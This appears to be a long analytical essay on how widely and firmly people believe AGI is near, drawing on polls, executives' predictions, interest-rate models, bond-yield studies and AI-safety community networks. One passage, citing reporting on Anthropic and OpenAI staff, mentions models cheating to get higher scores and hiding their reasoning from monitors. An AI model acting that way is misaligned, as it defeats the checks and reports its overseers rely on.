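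In every version of the question, the researchers' combined forecast put the 50% date well beyond ten years. The public's answers fell on both sides of ten years in the polls of autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Wording may therefore affect whether the typical American counts as having a short timeline, while for the researchers it only changes how late the date is.

### Telling a belief from a guess

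The simplest way to check whether survey answers express a belief is to offer a "don't know" option. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, between 12% and 20% of Americans chose "not sure" when asked how capable AI already was at various jobs. In a survey by Elon University (2025), 20% chose "I don't know" when asked how interacting with AI would change the essence of being human by 2035. The other 80% gave an answer, though hardly anyone can have had a considered view on that question, so the option screens out only some of the guesses.

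Many people also use the "not sure" option sensibly. When Yahoo/YouGov asked how much money had helped two baseball teams reach the World Series, 49% were not sure. Still, 72% neither watched nor planned to watch, so at least 23% of respondents gave an opinion about a contest they weren't following. The question gave each team's spending on players, which would have helped them guess. Descriptions of AI in a poll can help people guess in the same way.

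Repeat interviews are more informative. Suppose a pollster asks the same people twice whether AGI will arrive within ten years, and that everyone either has a settled view or tosses a coin. Then:

Share who give the same answer twice = share with a settled view + ½ × share who guess

If people without a settled view guess at random between "yes" and "no", then half of the sample has a settled view when 75% give the same answer in both interviews, and only a fifth does when 60% do. Guessers may instead lean towards "yes" or remember their earlier answer, which would make this estimate too high. News between the interviews can change real beliefs, which would make it too low.

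By this test, the participants in the 2022 extinction tournament held settled views. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few of them changed their minds over several months of debate, even though it paid people for persuading others. Stubbornness would produce the same result, but it would also mean that participants already held these opinions and didn't make them up when asked.

Pollsters can also ask how confident people are, or how much they have thought about a subject. Self-ratings are easy to inflate. In the October 2025 poll, 54% of Americans were confident that they could tell whether AI or a person had made something online, but 56% had at some point mistaken AI-made content for something real. Only 21% were confident that other people could tell. Asking about past thought may work better, because pollsters can compare people who have thought a lot about the subject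 with those who haven't. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, those who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. The median for the whole group was the same, so prior thought seemed to make little difference on that question. A similar comparison of the public's timelines would show whether early dates come mainly from people who have never considered the subject.

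Offering money for accurate forecasts gives respondents a reason to think before they answer. But nobody can score a ten-year forecast for ten years, and few people will think harder today for a small prize in 2036. LEAP asked how its own panel would vote partly to make forecasts scoreable. A reward of that kind, however, goes to whoever best predicts the other panelists, and a person can do that well without sharing their beliefs.

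## Public statements, market prices and personal choices

Someone who makes up a date for a pollster loses nothing if it is wrong. People who announce a date publicly risk their reputations, and those who invest money or choose a career because of it can lose much more. Public statements and actions may therefore be better evidence of settled views than polls are, although people also have other reasons to make bold predictions or sell bonds.

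### Dates from company leaders

The heads of several AI companies have publicly given very short timelines. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected these predictions in late 2025:

| Speaker | Made in | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 |
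| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early 2025 | AGI will "probably" exist before President Trump's term ends | January 2029 |

Only Musk's first deadline has passed, so the other predictions could still come true. His first prediction appears to have been wrong. Almost eleven months after the deadline, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that even the companies' unreleased models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. That is a harder test than Musk's, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is "more intelligent" than a person. By then, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years.

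More cautious forecasters have also been wrong. In 2022, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025.

Musk, Amodei and Altman benefit if others believe their timelines. Their companies need enormous investment, and an investor who thinks AGI is three years away will pay more for a share of a company that might build it. They may still be sincere, since someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to start or run such a company.

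Some other executives who sell AI products are less enthusiastic. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, has called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", though he may be objecting to building it rather than predicting when it could arrive. Mark Zuckerberg says superintelligence is "in sight", a phrase that gives no date, while Meta spends billions of dollars trying to build it.

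It is also unclear how many of these leaders count as outsiders. Effective Altruism Forum members included Musk on their list of prominent outsiders, but much of Anthropic's early funding came from people close to effective altruism.

### Warnings without dates

In November 2026, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

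None of the warnings that Mills quotes includes a year. One researcher said that if companies keep making models smarter until they are "actually smarter than us", the models will be able to trick people. Someone who wants to stop training now probably expects dangerous AI fairly soon, but they could also be reacting to what existing models do, such as cheating to get higher scores and hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

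Senior staff have given similar warnings under their own names. In September 2026 Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry.

These warnings seem less self-serving than a promise that AGI is near, because slower releases cost the companies money. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. But saying that unreleased models are too powerful for the public also advertises them. The sources were anonymous, so nobody can check how many of them read LessWrong, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the staff.

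More than 100,000 people signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. They included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Most signatories probably had nothing to gain financially, and most can't have been active effective altruists. If all 11,419 people who logged in to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 had signed, they would have been at most about 11% of signatories.

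Signing doesn't require believing that superintelligence is imminent, although Gizmodo describes signatories as people who believe it is. A person can want to ban something that is fifty years away, and Hinton's range for when AGI might arrive extends well beyond ten years.

Politicians' positions can be just as hard to interpret. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. But a government might want to lead in AI for commercial and military reasons without expecting AGI.

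Central bankers have to forecast long-run growth, and they have made fairly modest claims about AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in 2026 that AI would probably give productivity a lasting boost, and that he had raised his long-run estimate of interest rates "modestly" because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation. Neither seems to be describing an economy that AI transforms within a decade.

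Many economists expect even less. In a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, nearly 60% said AI would probably have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, according to the investment newsletter post *Divergent*. The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. People who expect AI to bring explosive growth or human extinction soon should strongly disagree with those economists.

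### Why short timelines should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explained why on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023. Their argument starts from the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation.

1. People save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save, because an extra $1,000 will matter less to them then.
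2. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct in ten years also has less reason to save, because nobody will be alive to spend the money.
3. If many people save less or borrow more, there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to offer higher interest.

Extinction has this effect even when it is far from certain. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and they can borrow $10 until then at no interest. On average they expect to repay only $5, so borrowing is attractive to them at any interest rate below 100%.

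The Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics, expresses the link between growth and interest:

Real interest rate = time preference + growth rate ÷ elasticity of substitution

Time preference is how much people favour spending now over spending later, and it includes the chance of dying first. The elasticity of substitution measures how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another in return for interest. Chow and colleagues set time preference at 1% and the elasticity at 1. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, the rule gives:

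1% + 2% ÷ 1 = 3%

If AI raised growth to 30% a year, it would give:

1% + 30% ÷ 1 = 31%

The second figure assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. To allow for doubt, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year and then causes either 30% growth or extinction. The table shows how much each forecast would add to the real interest rate on a 30-year loan.

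| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

For the two shortest timelines, the increase is close to the chance of transformative AI arriving in any given year. An even chance within five years is about 13% a year, and an even chance within ten years is about 7%. Once transformative AI arrives, a bond's repayment is worth almost nothing to its owner, because the owner is either extremely rich or dead. Lenders therefore want about the same compensation as they would for lending to someone with the same yearly chance of never repaying.

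The rate in the model depends little on whether AI turns out well. With the 45% forecast, the rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if AI is certain to kill everyone.

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive within ten years, or the market was badly wrong. Later in 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

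### AGI without explosive growth

The model tests for belief in 30% growth or extinction, which is more extreme than belief in a short timeline. A person can expect AGI within ten years without expecting either outcome, and this milder belief would affect interest rates much less. If investors saw a 50% chance that growth would rise from 2% to 5% ten years from now and stay there, the 30-year rate would rise by less than one percentage point, using the same settings for time preference and elasticity.

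The median LEAP expert expected 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin accepted that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expect 5% growth. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth or extinction soon, but weak evidence about whether they expect AGI.

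Other critics doubt that explosive growth would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods rather than more of the old ones, people may want to save to buy them. For example, someone who expects treatments for ageing to go on sale in fifteen years has a good reason to save now.

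The gains could also go to a small group. If only the owners of AI companies expect to become rich, everyone else may keep saving as before. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates roughly reflect investors' views, weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

The economist Caleb Maresca has published models in which the prospect of AI replacing workers can raise or lower interest rates, according to the financial news company Blockworks. In one, people race to buy stakes in AI because owning it will be the only way to earn money, which raises rates. In the other, workers who can't buy risky investments rush to save before they lose their wages, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. If the second model is right, low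 rates could coexist with a widespread belief that AI will soon replace human workers.

Past data somewhat support the simpler theory. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. But the data cover only a few decades of ordinary growth, and nobody has observed how investors behave when they expect growth of 30%.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

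A low interest rate could have many causes, so some economists have studied how rates change when investors learn something new about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If each release convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, government bond yields should have risen.

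Bond yields fell around AI releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. In the study's main model, the average release lowered either the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points or expected growth by about half as much.

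Andrews and Farboodi (2025) conclude in *Pricing Transformative AI* that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since news about AI moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to it. But the model cannot show which outcome investors have in mind, because "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on bond prices, as the first version of the study explained. The later version adds other possible reasons for these price movements, such as AI improving the government's finances and so making its debt safer.

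The results are hard to take literally. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), the first version's estimates imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by three percentage points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, or about one in four over ten years, and then lose most of that belief while AI was rapidly improving, which I find implausible.

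Björkegren added open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around 24 closed releases and rose by about the same amount around 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. If bond traders were mainly revising their timelines, the direction of the forecast change should have mattered more than whether a model was open.

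In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI news could explain why interest rates have risen since 2020. They added up the changes in four estimates of the neutral real rate during three-day windows around AI releases. The neutral rate rose by about one percentage point overall, but fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points within those windows. The sample is short, and investors may have changed their minds between releases, which this method would miss. Rates should rise if belief in explosive growth or extinction is spreading, but none of these studies found clear evidence that AI progress was raising them.

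### Interest rates in late 2026

Real interest rates are now much higher than when Chow and colleagues wrote. In August 2026 the American 30-year real yield was around 3%, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), compared with 1.6% at the end of 2022.

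The 30-year rate has risen by about 1.4 percentage points, still far less than the 6.5 points that the model implies for an even chance of transformative AI within ten years. If growing belief in transformative AI explained the entire rise, investors would have raised their estimate of its yearly chance by about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly 13% over ten years. Halperin said in March 2026, when the rate was 2.75%, that it was nothing like what he would expect if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe.

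Much of the rise in rates probably has nothing to do with beliefs about AI timelines. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can push up rates even if lenders have no opinion about AGI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Governments are borrowing heavily too, with an American deficit of about $1.9 trillion. A third explanation, from Klein (2026) in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, is that traders have become more confident about ordinary growth. American incomes and spending were rising by about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation.

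Two episodes in autumn 2026 seem to support different explanations of long-term interest rates. On 15 October, the 30-year yield, not adjusted for inflation, fell by 0.1 percentage points to 5.43%, despite two inflation reports that would normally have raised it. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, linked the fall to worries about AI. But when AI shares fell after the November elections, the longest-term rates did not fall with them. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as evidence that government debt is keeping long-term rates high.

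Brooks looked at the interest rate that investors expect for a ten-year period starting ten years from now. If AGI arrived within a decade and caused explosive growth, rates should be highest in that period. The expected rate did not fall during a week when investors feared that new rules would slow data centre construction. That suggests hopes for AI were not keeping the rate high, although one week is a short test, and investors may have expected the rules to delay AI by only a year or two.

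Share prices have reacted more strongly. In February 2026 a widely shared essay by Citrini, written as if from June 2028, described AI replacing office workers and causing a collapse in spending. The stock market fell at about the same time. According to *Divergent*, shares in financial services, property brokers and freight companies fell sharply that month as investors worried about automation. But an investor who doubts short timelines might still sell those shares, either because they see a 10% chance that AI will ruin the companies or because they expect AI to take over routine office work soon without becoming generally intelligent.

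### Prices reflect money rather than the number of believers

A pension fund manager with $100 billion affects bond prices far more than a million people with no savings. Half of all adults could firmly expect AGI within ten years, and interest rates might still barely change if those adults owned few assets or didn't connect AGI with their savings. A few very rich believers could also move prices while almost everyone else disagreed.

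Chow and colleagues argue that a few believers should be enough to correct the market, because they could make so much money. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone betting against it would profit. They estimate that a total of $1 trillion or more is at stake in American government bonds.

But the bet is risky even for someone who is right about AI. Rates could fall for several years first, and the investor might run out of money before they rose. If AI killed everyone suddenly, there would be no time to collect. A believer might prefer to buy shares in AI companies, which would pay off even if AI were merely very profitable. So low rates show only that investors with short timelines have not bet enough against bonds to push rates up, and there could still be many such investors.

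### Careers, study and saving

Some people in the online communities have acted on their beliefs. According to Chow and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly that he was, or had been, betting against 30-year government bonds. Halperin describes people in San Francisco moving tens of billions of dollars, changing careers and building organisations because they expect something like another industrial revolution soon. The online communities are strongest in the same area, so these choices don't show that the belief has spread far beyond them.

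Studies of people who expect to die early suggest how a firm belief in extinction might affect ordinary life. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. A few studies from the Cold War found that people saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely, though Chow and colleagues consider this evidence much weaker.

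People might change their saving and study in similar ways whether they expected AGI to bring extinction or great wealth within a decade, but other expectations about AGI would have different effects. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI in 2032 should save more now, while someone who expects AI to make everyone rich should save less. One student might leave university to join an AI company before it is too late, and another might stay because they expect there to be no jobs. Researchers would therefore learn little about timelines from data on saving or enrolment unless they also asked people why they had changed their plans.

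The same problem applies to the half of Americans who told pollsters in autumn 2025 that they expected superhuman AI within five years. If they had all believed it firmly and expected it to make them rich or kill them, many should have stopped paying into pensions. Interest rates show no sign of a fall in saving on that scale, but the respondents may have expected superhuman AI to change their own lives very little.

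## Social networks and sources of information

Two people who both expect AGI by 2032 may have persuaded each other, read the same essay, or independently drawn the same conclusion from using a chatbot. Polls and interest rates would look the same in all three cases. Researchers have mapped who works with, follows and funds whom in AI safety, but they have rarely recorded when the people in these networks expected AGI.

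### Maps of the community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the fullest description of how the online communities form beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues studied what they call the AI safety "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

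They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and give the example of an invented student who joins a university group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. By then, much of what the student has read about the future of AI has come through one network.

The study describes how someone could absorb a belief this way, but it doesn't count how many people did or compare their timelines before and after. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the study to warn that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and risk a "monoculture" in which everyone thinks alike, though a warning about this risk doesn't show that a monoculture exists.

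The design of the forums might add to that risk. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that LessWrong moderators read every newcomer's first contribution and that some users' votes count for more than others'. These rules could favour accepted opinions, but they could also reward good criticism, and some of the most detailed attacks on short timelines have appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics here means work on present harms, such as biased systems and unaccountable companies. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field.

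The figure probably exaggerates the separation, because an author's label depends on the papers they wrote. Two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety label, so co-authors tend to get the same label. Also, 51% of these authors had used keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between AI safety and AI ethics, and concluded that a few people connect the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of that concentration has little to do with the divide. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors were linked within five steps through co-authors, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

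If people in AI ethics are more likely to doubt that AGI is near, this separation could keep their doubts from reaching safety researchers. But people can read each other's work without writing papers together. The map also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument about timelines takes place, and it does not show when any of the researchers expect AGI.

The nearest thing to a study of who follows whom is *AI discourse analyzed*. Its author chose about 50 Twitter accounts with good discussions of AI, used data on whom they followed to find more, and ranked accounts by their standing in the network. The author then collected 400,000 tweets from the top 740 or so, and a language model summarised each account's views. These fell into five groups:

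- The "pragmatic safety establishment" expects AGI or superintelligence within five to ten years and thinks good institutions and engineering can make it safe.
- The "high P(doom)ers" think superintelligence will kill everyone by default.
- The "frontier capability maximizers" want to build AGI by making models ever larger.
- The "open source democratizers" want anyone to be able to download and study models.
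- The "paradigm skeptics" think language models won't lead to AGI and that AGI is not imminent.

One person's choice of 50 accounts shaped the whole network. The author also excluded accounts with more than 300,000 followers, so the map omits many of the people the public hears from most. This closely connected network still contained a group of sceptics, so following the same people evidently doesn't make everyone agree. The language model also guessed each person's timeline, but the post doesn't compare those guesses with whom the person follows.

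Nobody seems to have published a map of who follows or cites whom on AI timelines that also records when each person came to their view.

### Money and personal ties

A small group of funders pays for much of AI safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Donors close to effective altruism also pay for many of the programmes that train new researchers. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's own main funder.)

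The personal ties are close as well. Researchers and funders in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices and homes and have relationships with one another. The founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, used to work at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer raises the concern that people in such a small community may mistake groupthink for truth, though most of its sources thought everyone was acting in good faith.

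Funding can produce agreement because funders choose people who already expect AGI soon, or because people adopt a funder's view to get a grant. The spending figures are consistent with both explanations, and also with funders who don't have short timelines but are acting on a small chance of AGI soon.

Some people accepted effective altruist funding without adopting the movement's ideas. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study of the community began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into effective altruist causes. Ahmed said some computer science professors used his foundation's grants to take a semester off teaching and saw the money as an ordinary grant. She had also met people wearing effective altruism clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all of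 its ideas.

The AI safety field is also taking in many newcomers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Many applicants presumably became interested after ChatGPT came out, and some may have had short timelines before they met anyone in the field.

### Whom members defer to

In October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could rank up to three choices. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher whose report had put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050.

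The survey's organisers had expected fewer respondents to rely on their own judgement. They suspected that people with independent views were more likely to respond, perhaps because the community admires independent thinking. They also suspected that some of the people respondents chose less often deferred to those chosen more often, so the chains of deference were probably longer than the answers showed.

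Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everything people knew about timelines came from about ten people, but the survey was far too small to confirm this. Clarke wanted anyone who gives a date to name the people they got it from.

People often can't tell whether they were persuaded by the evidence or by trust in the person presenting it. One participant said their view was "very largely affected" by Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years, even though they would have given both less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. A reply to Clarke's post argued that technical reasons can hide deference. For example, someone hears that AGI is a certain number of years away because of some fact about computer chips, and thinks the fact persuaded them when they actually trusted the speaker. Clarke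 admitted to having done this many times.

*Tools for deferring gracefully* points out that a person might have time to become an expert on one or two important questions and must defer to others on the rest. But it warns that deference can make a question look settled when it isn't, and can lead many people to make the same mistake at once.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose five people must say in turn whether AGI will come "soon" or "late", and at first they consider both equally likely. Each has one private clue, which is right two-thirds of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them.

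| Person | Private clue | Earlier verdicts | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Soon | None | Soon |
| Second | Soon | Soon | Soon |
| Third | Late | Soon, soon | Soon |
| Fourth | Late | Soon, soon, soon | Soon |
| Fifth | Late | Soon, soon, soon, soon | Soon |

The third person's clue points to "late", but the first two answers reveal that two other clues pointed to "soon", so the third person sensibly says "soon". The fourth person learns nothing from that answer, because the third would have said "soon" with either clue. The fourth and fifth people also have "late" clues, but they face the same choice as the third and say "soon" too. All five therefore say "soon", although three of the five clues pointed to "late". This is an information cascade, and it would continue if a thousand more people joined.

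Cascades can easily settle on the wrong answer. If AGI will really come late, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two clues both mislead and a 4 in 9 chance that both are right. Otherwise the first two people disagree, assuming that anyone who is torn follows their own clue, and the next person starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore:

1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

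If 59 people instead voted on their own clues without hearing anyone else, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Real forecasters give probabilities and reasons, which reveal much more than a one-word verdict, so cascades among them should be weaker. Some forecasters also try to prevent cascades. One commenter on *Broad timelines* usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, so that listeners don't count the same opinion twice. But the commenter found it hard to separate what they would believe independently from what they believed after deferring to others, because they had formed their views by talking to many people.

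### How many independent opinions there are

A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large group:

Effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Here n is the number of people, and the correlation measures how similar their errors tend to be. At 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict anyone else's, and at 1 everyone makes the same error.

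The formula comes from asking how accurate the group's average is. If each person's error has variance V (a measure of how large errors tend to be), then the error of the average has variance:

(V ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The average for a smaller group of m fully independent people would have variance V ÷ m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent people.

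| Average correlation | 59 opinions are worth | 1,000 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

In 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism published the timelines of 59 AI safety leaders. If their errors had an average correlation of 0.1, their answers would provide about as much information as nine independent opinions. If the correlation were 0.5, the equivalent would be about two, and in either case surveying a thousand similar people would barely increase the number.

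Nobody knows how strongly forecasters' errors about AGI are correlated. Researchers can't calculate anyone's error until AGI arrives, and a single survey of predicted dates wouldn't reveal the correlation anyway. Shorter-term forecasts offer a hint that errors are shared. As a group, the volunteers who predicted 2025's AI progress underestimated AI companies' revenue, so their errors on that question tended to be in the same direction.

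A high correlation could arise even if the leaders had never spoken to one another. If they all relied on the same misleading chart of AI progress, they would all be wrong in the same direction. The formula can therefore show how much evidence their agreement provides, but not whether the belief spread from person to person.

### Do short timelines spread because of hype?

Some members of these online communities think their own community has talked itself into believing that timelines are short. One LessWrong participant discussed technology for increasing human intelligence with more than five funders close to effective altruism or LessWrong. All of them dismissed it because they believed timelines were short. The participant thought funders were allocating nearly all the money meant for reducing existential risk according to a consensus based mostly on "vibes".

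This is one person's memory of a few conversations, and the funders may have had other reasons for saying no. Another member replied that most people form most of their beliefs from general impressions, and that this often works well. The participant answered that AI timelines are unusually uncertain and exposed to hype. Some whole communities think AGI is a century away, so agreement within any one community is weak evidence.

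A related complaint is that gripping forecasts spread further than dull ones. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* each have their own website, and outsiders hear about them far more often than about forecasts for the 2040s. One defender agreed that coverage is biased towards very short timelines but thought there was a good reason, since governments must act now only if AGI might come soon. A critic replied that the extra attention an exciting story gets is unlikely to match what it deserves. The defender agreed that scenarios with longer timelines would be welcome too.

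Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2019 essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" that people in AI face pressure to predict early dates for advanced AI, for instance because promising results soon helps to raise money.

Scott Alexander objected that anyone could write an equally convincing essay about the pressures to give late dates. He said an essay that listed the biases of Democrats but not those of Republicans would not show which party was more biased. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor replied that no one could write an equally strong essay about long timelines without lying, and that finding pressures in one direction doesn't remove those in the other.

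Some pressures may plausibly push people towards long timelines. One person with short timelines pointed out that the wider public considered early dates strange, so holding them risked looking foolish. Some people with short timelines also avoided explaining their reasons in public because they feared that the arguments would help others build dangerous AI. These pressures are probably weaker now that the heads of several AI companies predict AGI within a few years.

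The little direct evidence suggests that deference has made members' timelines longer. The same participant had once polled readers on the dates they reached through their own reasoning and the dates they believed after considering other people's opinions. The dates from their own reasoning were notably earlier. The commenter on *Broad timelines* also had a later median after deferring, although deference raised their probability of very short timelines. The poll was informal, and people may have absorbed from others the views they think of as their own. Still, if the communities had simply adopted short timelines from a few leaders, we'd expect deference to make people's dates earlier.

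Shared evidence could also explain much of the agreement. LessWrong readers, AI researchers and Metaculus users all moved their forecasts earlier as AI improved, and most AI researchers have little contact with the forums. But the groups moved at different times and ended up with different dates, so they may have weighed the evidence differently.

### Two routes out of the community

*AI 2027* shows how ideas from the communities reach outsiders. Kokotajlo and his co-authors finished a draft in December 2024 and published it in April 2025 after months of editing. Scott Alexander helped write it, and the website had charts that changed as visitors read. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, chose the scenario for the first video on its new YouTube channel.

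The message of *AI 2027* may have changed as it spread. *AI 2027* stated in a footnote on its front page that its authors' median dates for AGI were somewhat later than 2027, but someone who remembers only the title, or reads about it in a newspaper, could come away with a shorter timeline than its authors had. One LessWrong member feared that most people would treat a 10% chance of disaster as either impossible or certain.

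Users of two social networks reacted very differently to the scenario. In *AI discourse analyzed*, a second researcher compared Bluesky, whose users lean left, with Truth Social, whose users lean right. The language model GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each site and classed 64% of the Bluesky claims as "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. Some Truth Social users cited Yudkowsky and the *AI 2027* team in good faith, while on Bluesky the researcher found only hostility towards them. Although the researcher had less confidence in the Truth Social results and GPT-5 sometimes misread jokes, the comparison shows that people can hear a forecast and reject it.

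The same project ranked ai-2027.com ninth among the AI websites linked most often in the material it collected. That material included posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so the ranking is better evidence of the scenario's popularity inside the network than outside it.

No one appears to have surveyed the scenario's readers about their beliefs before and after reading it. The closest evidence is Field's experiment, in which a short text from *Situational Awareness* did not measurably change AI experts' opinions. A long story with a video might persuade ordinary readers more easily.

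Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers and company leaders, is another route. The two routes overlap, since Kokotajlo and Alexander appeared on the podcast to discuss *AI 2027* when it came out.

Patel's own timeline has recently become much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

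Patel gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. Anyone could see that progress without reading LessWrong, so evidence seems to have changed Patel's mind. But Patel had spent years talking to people with short timelines, and may have learned from them to treat success in mathematics as a sign that AGI was near. Patel's earlier estimate may also have been close to ten years, in which case the change shortened a timeline that was already fairly short.

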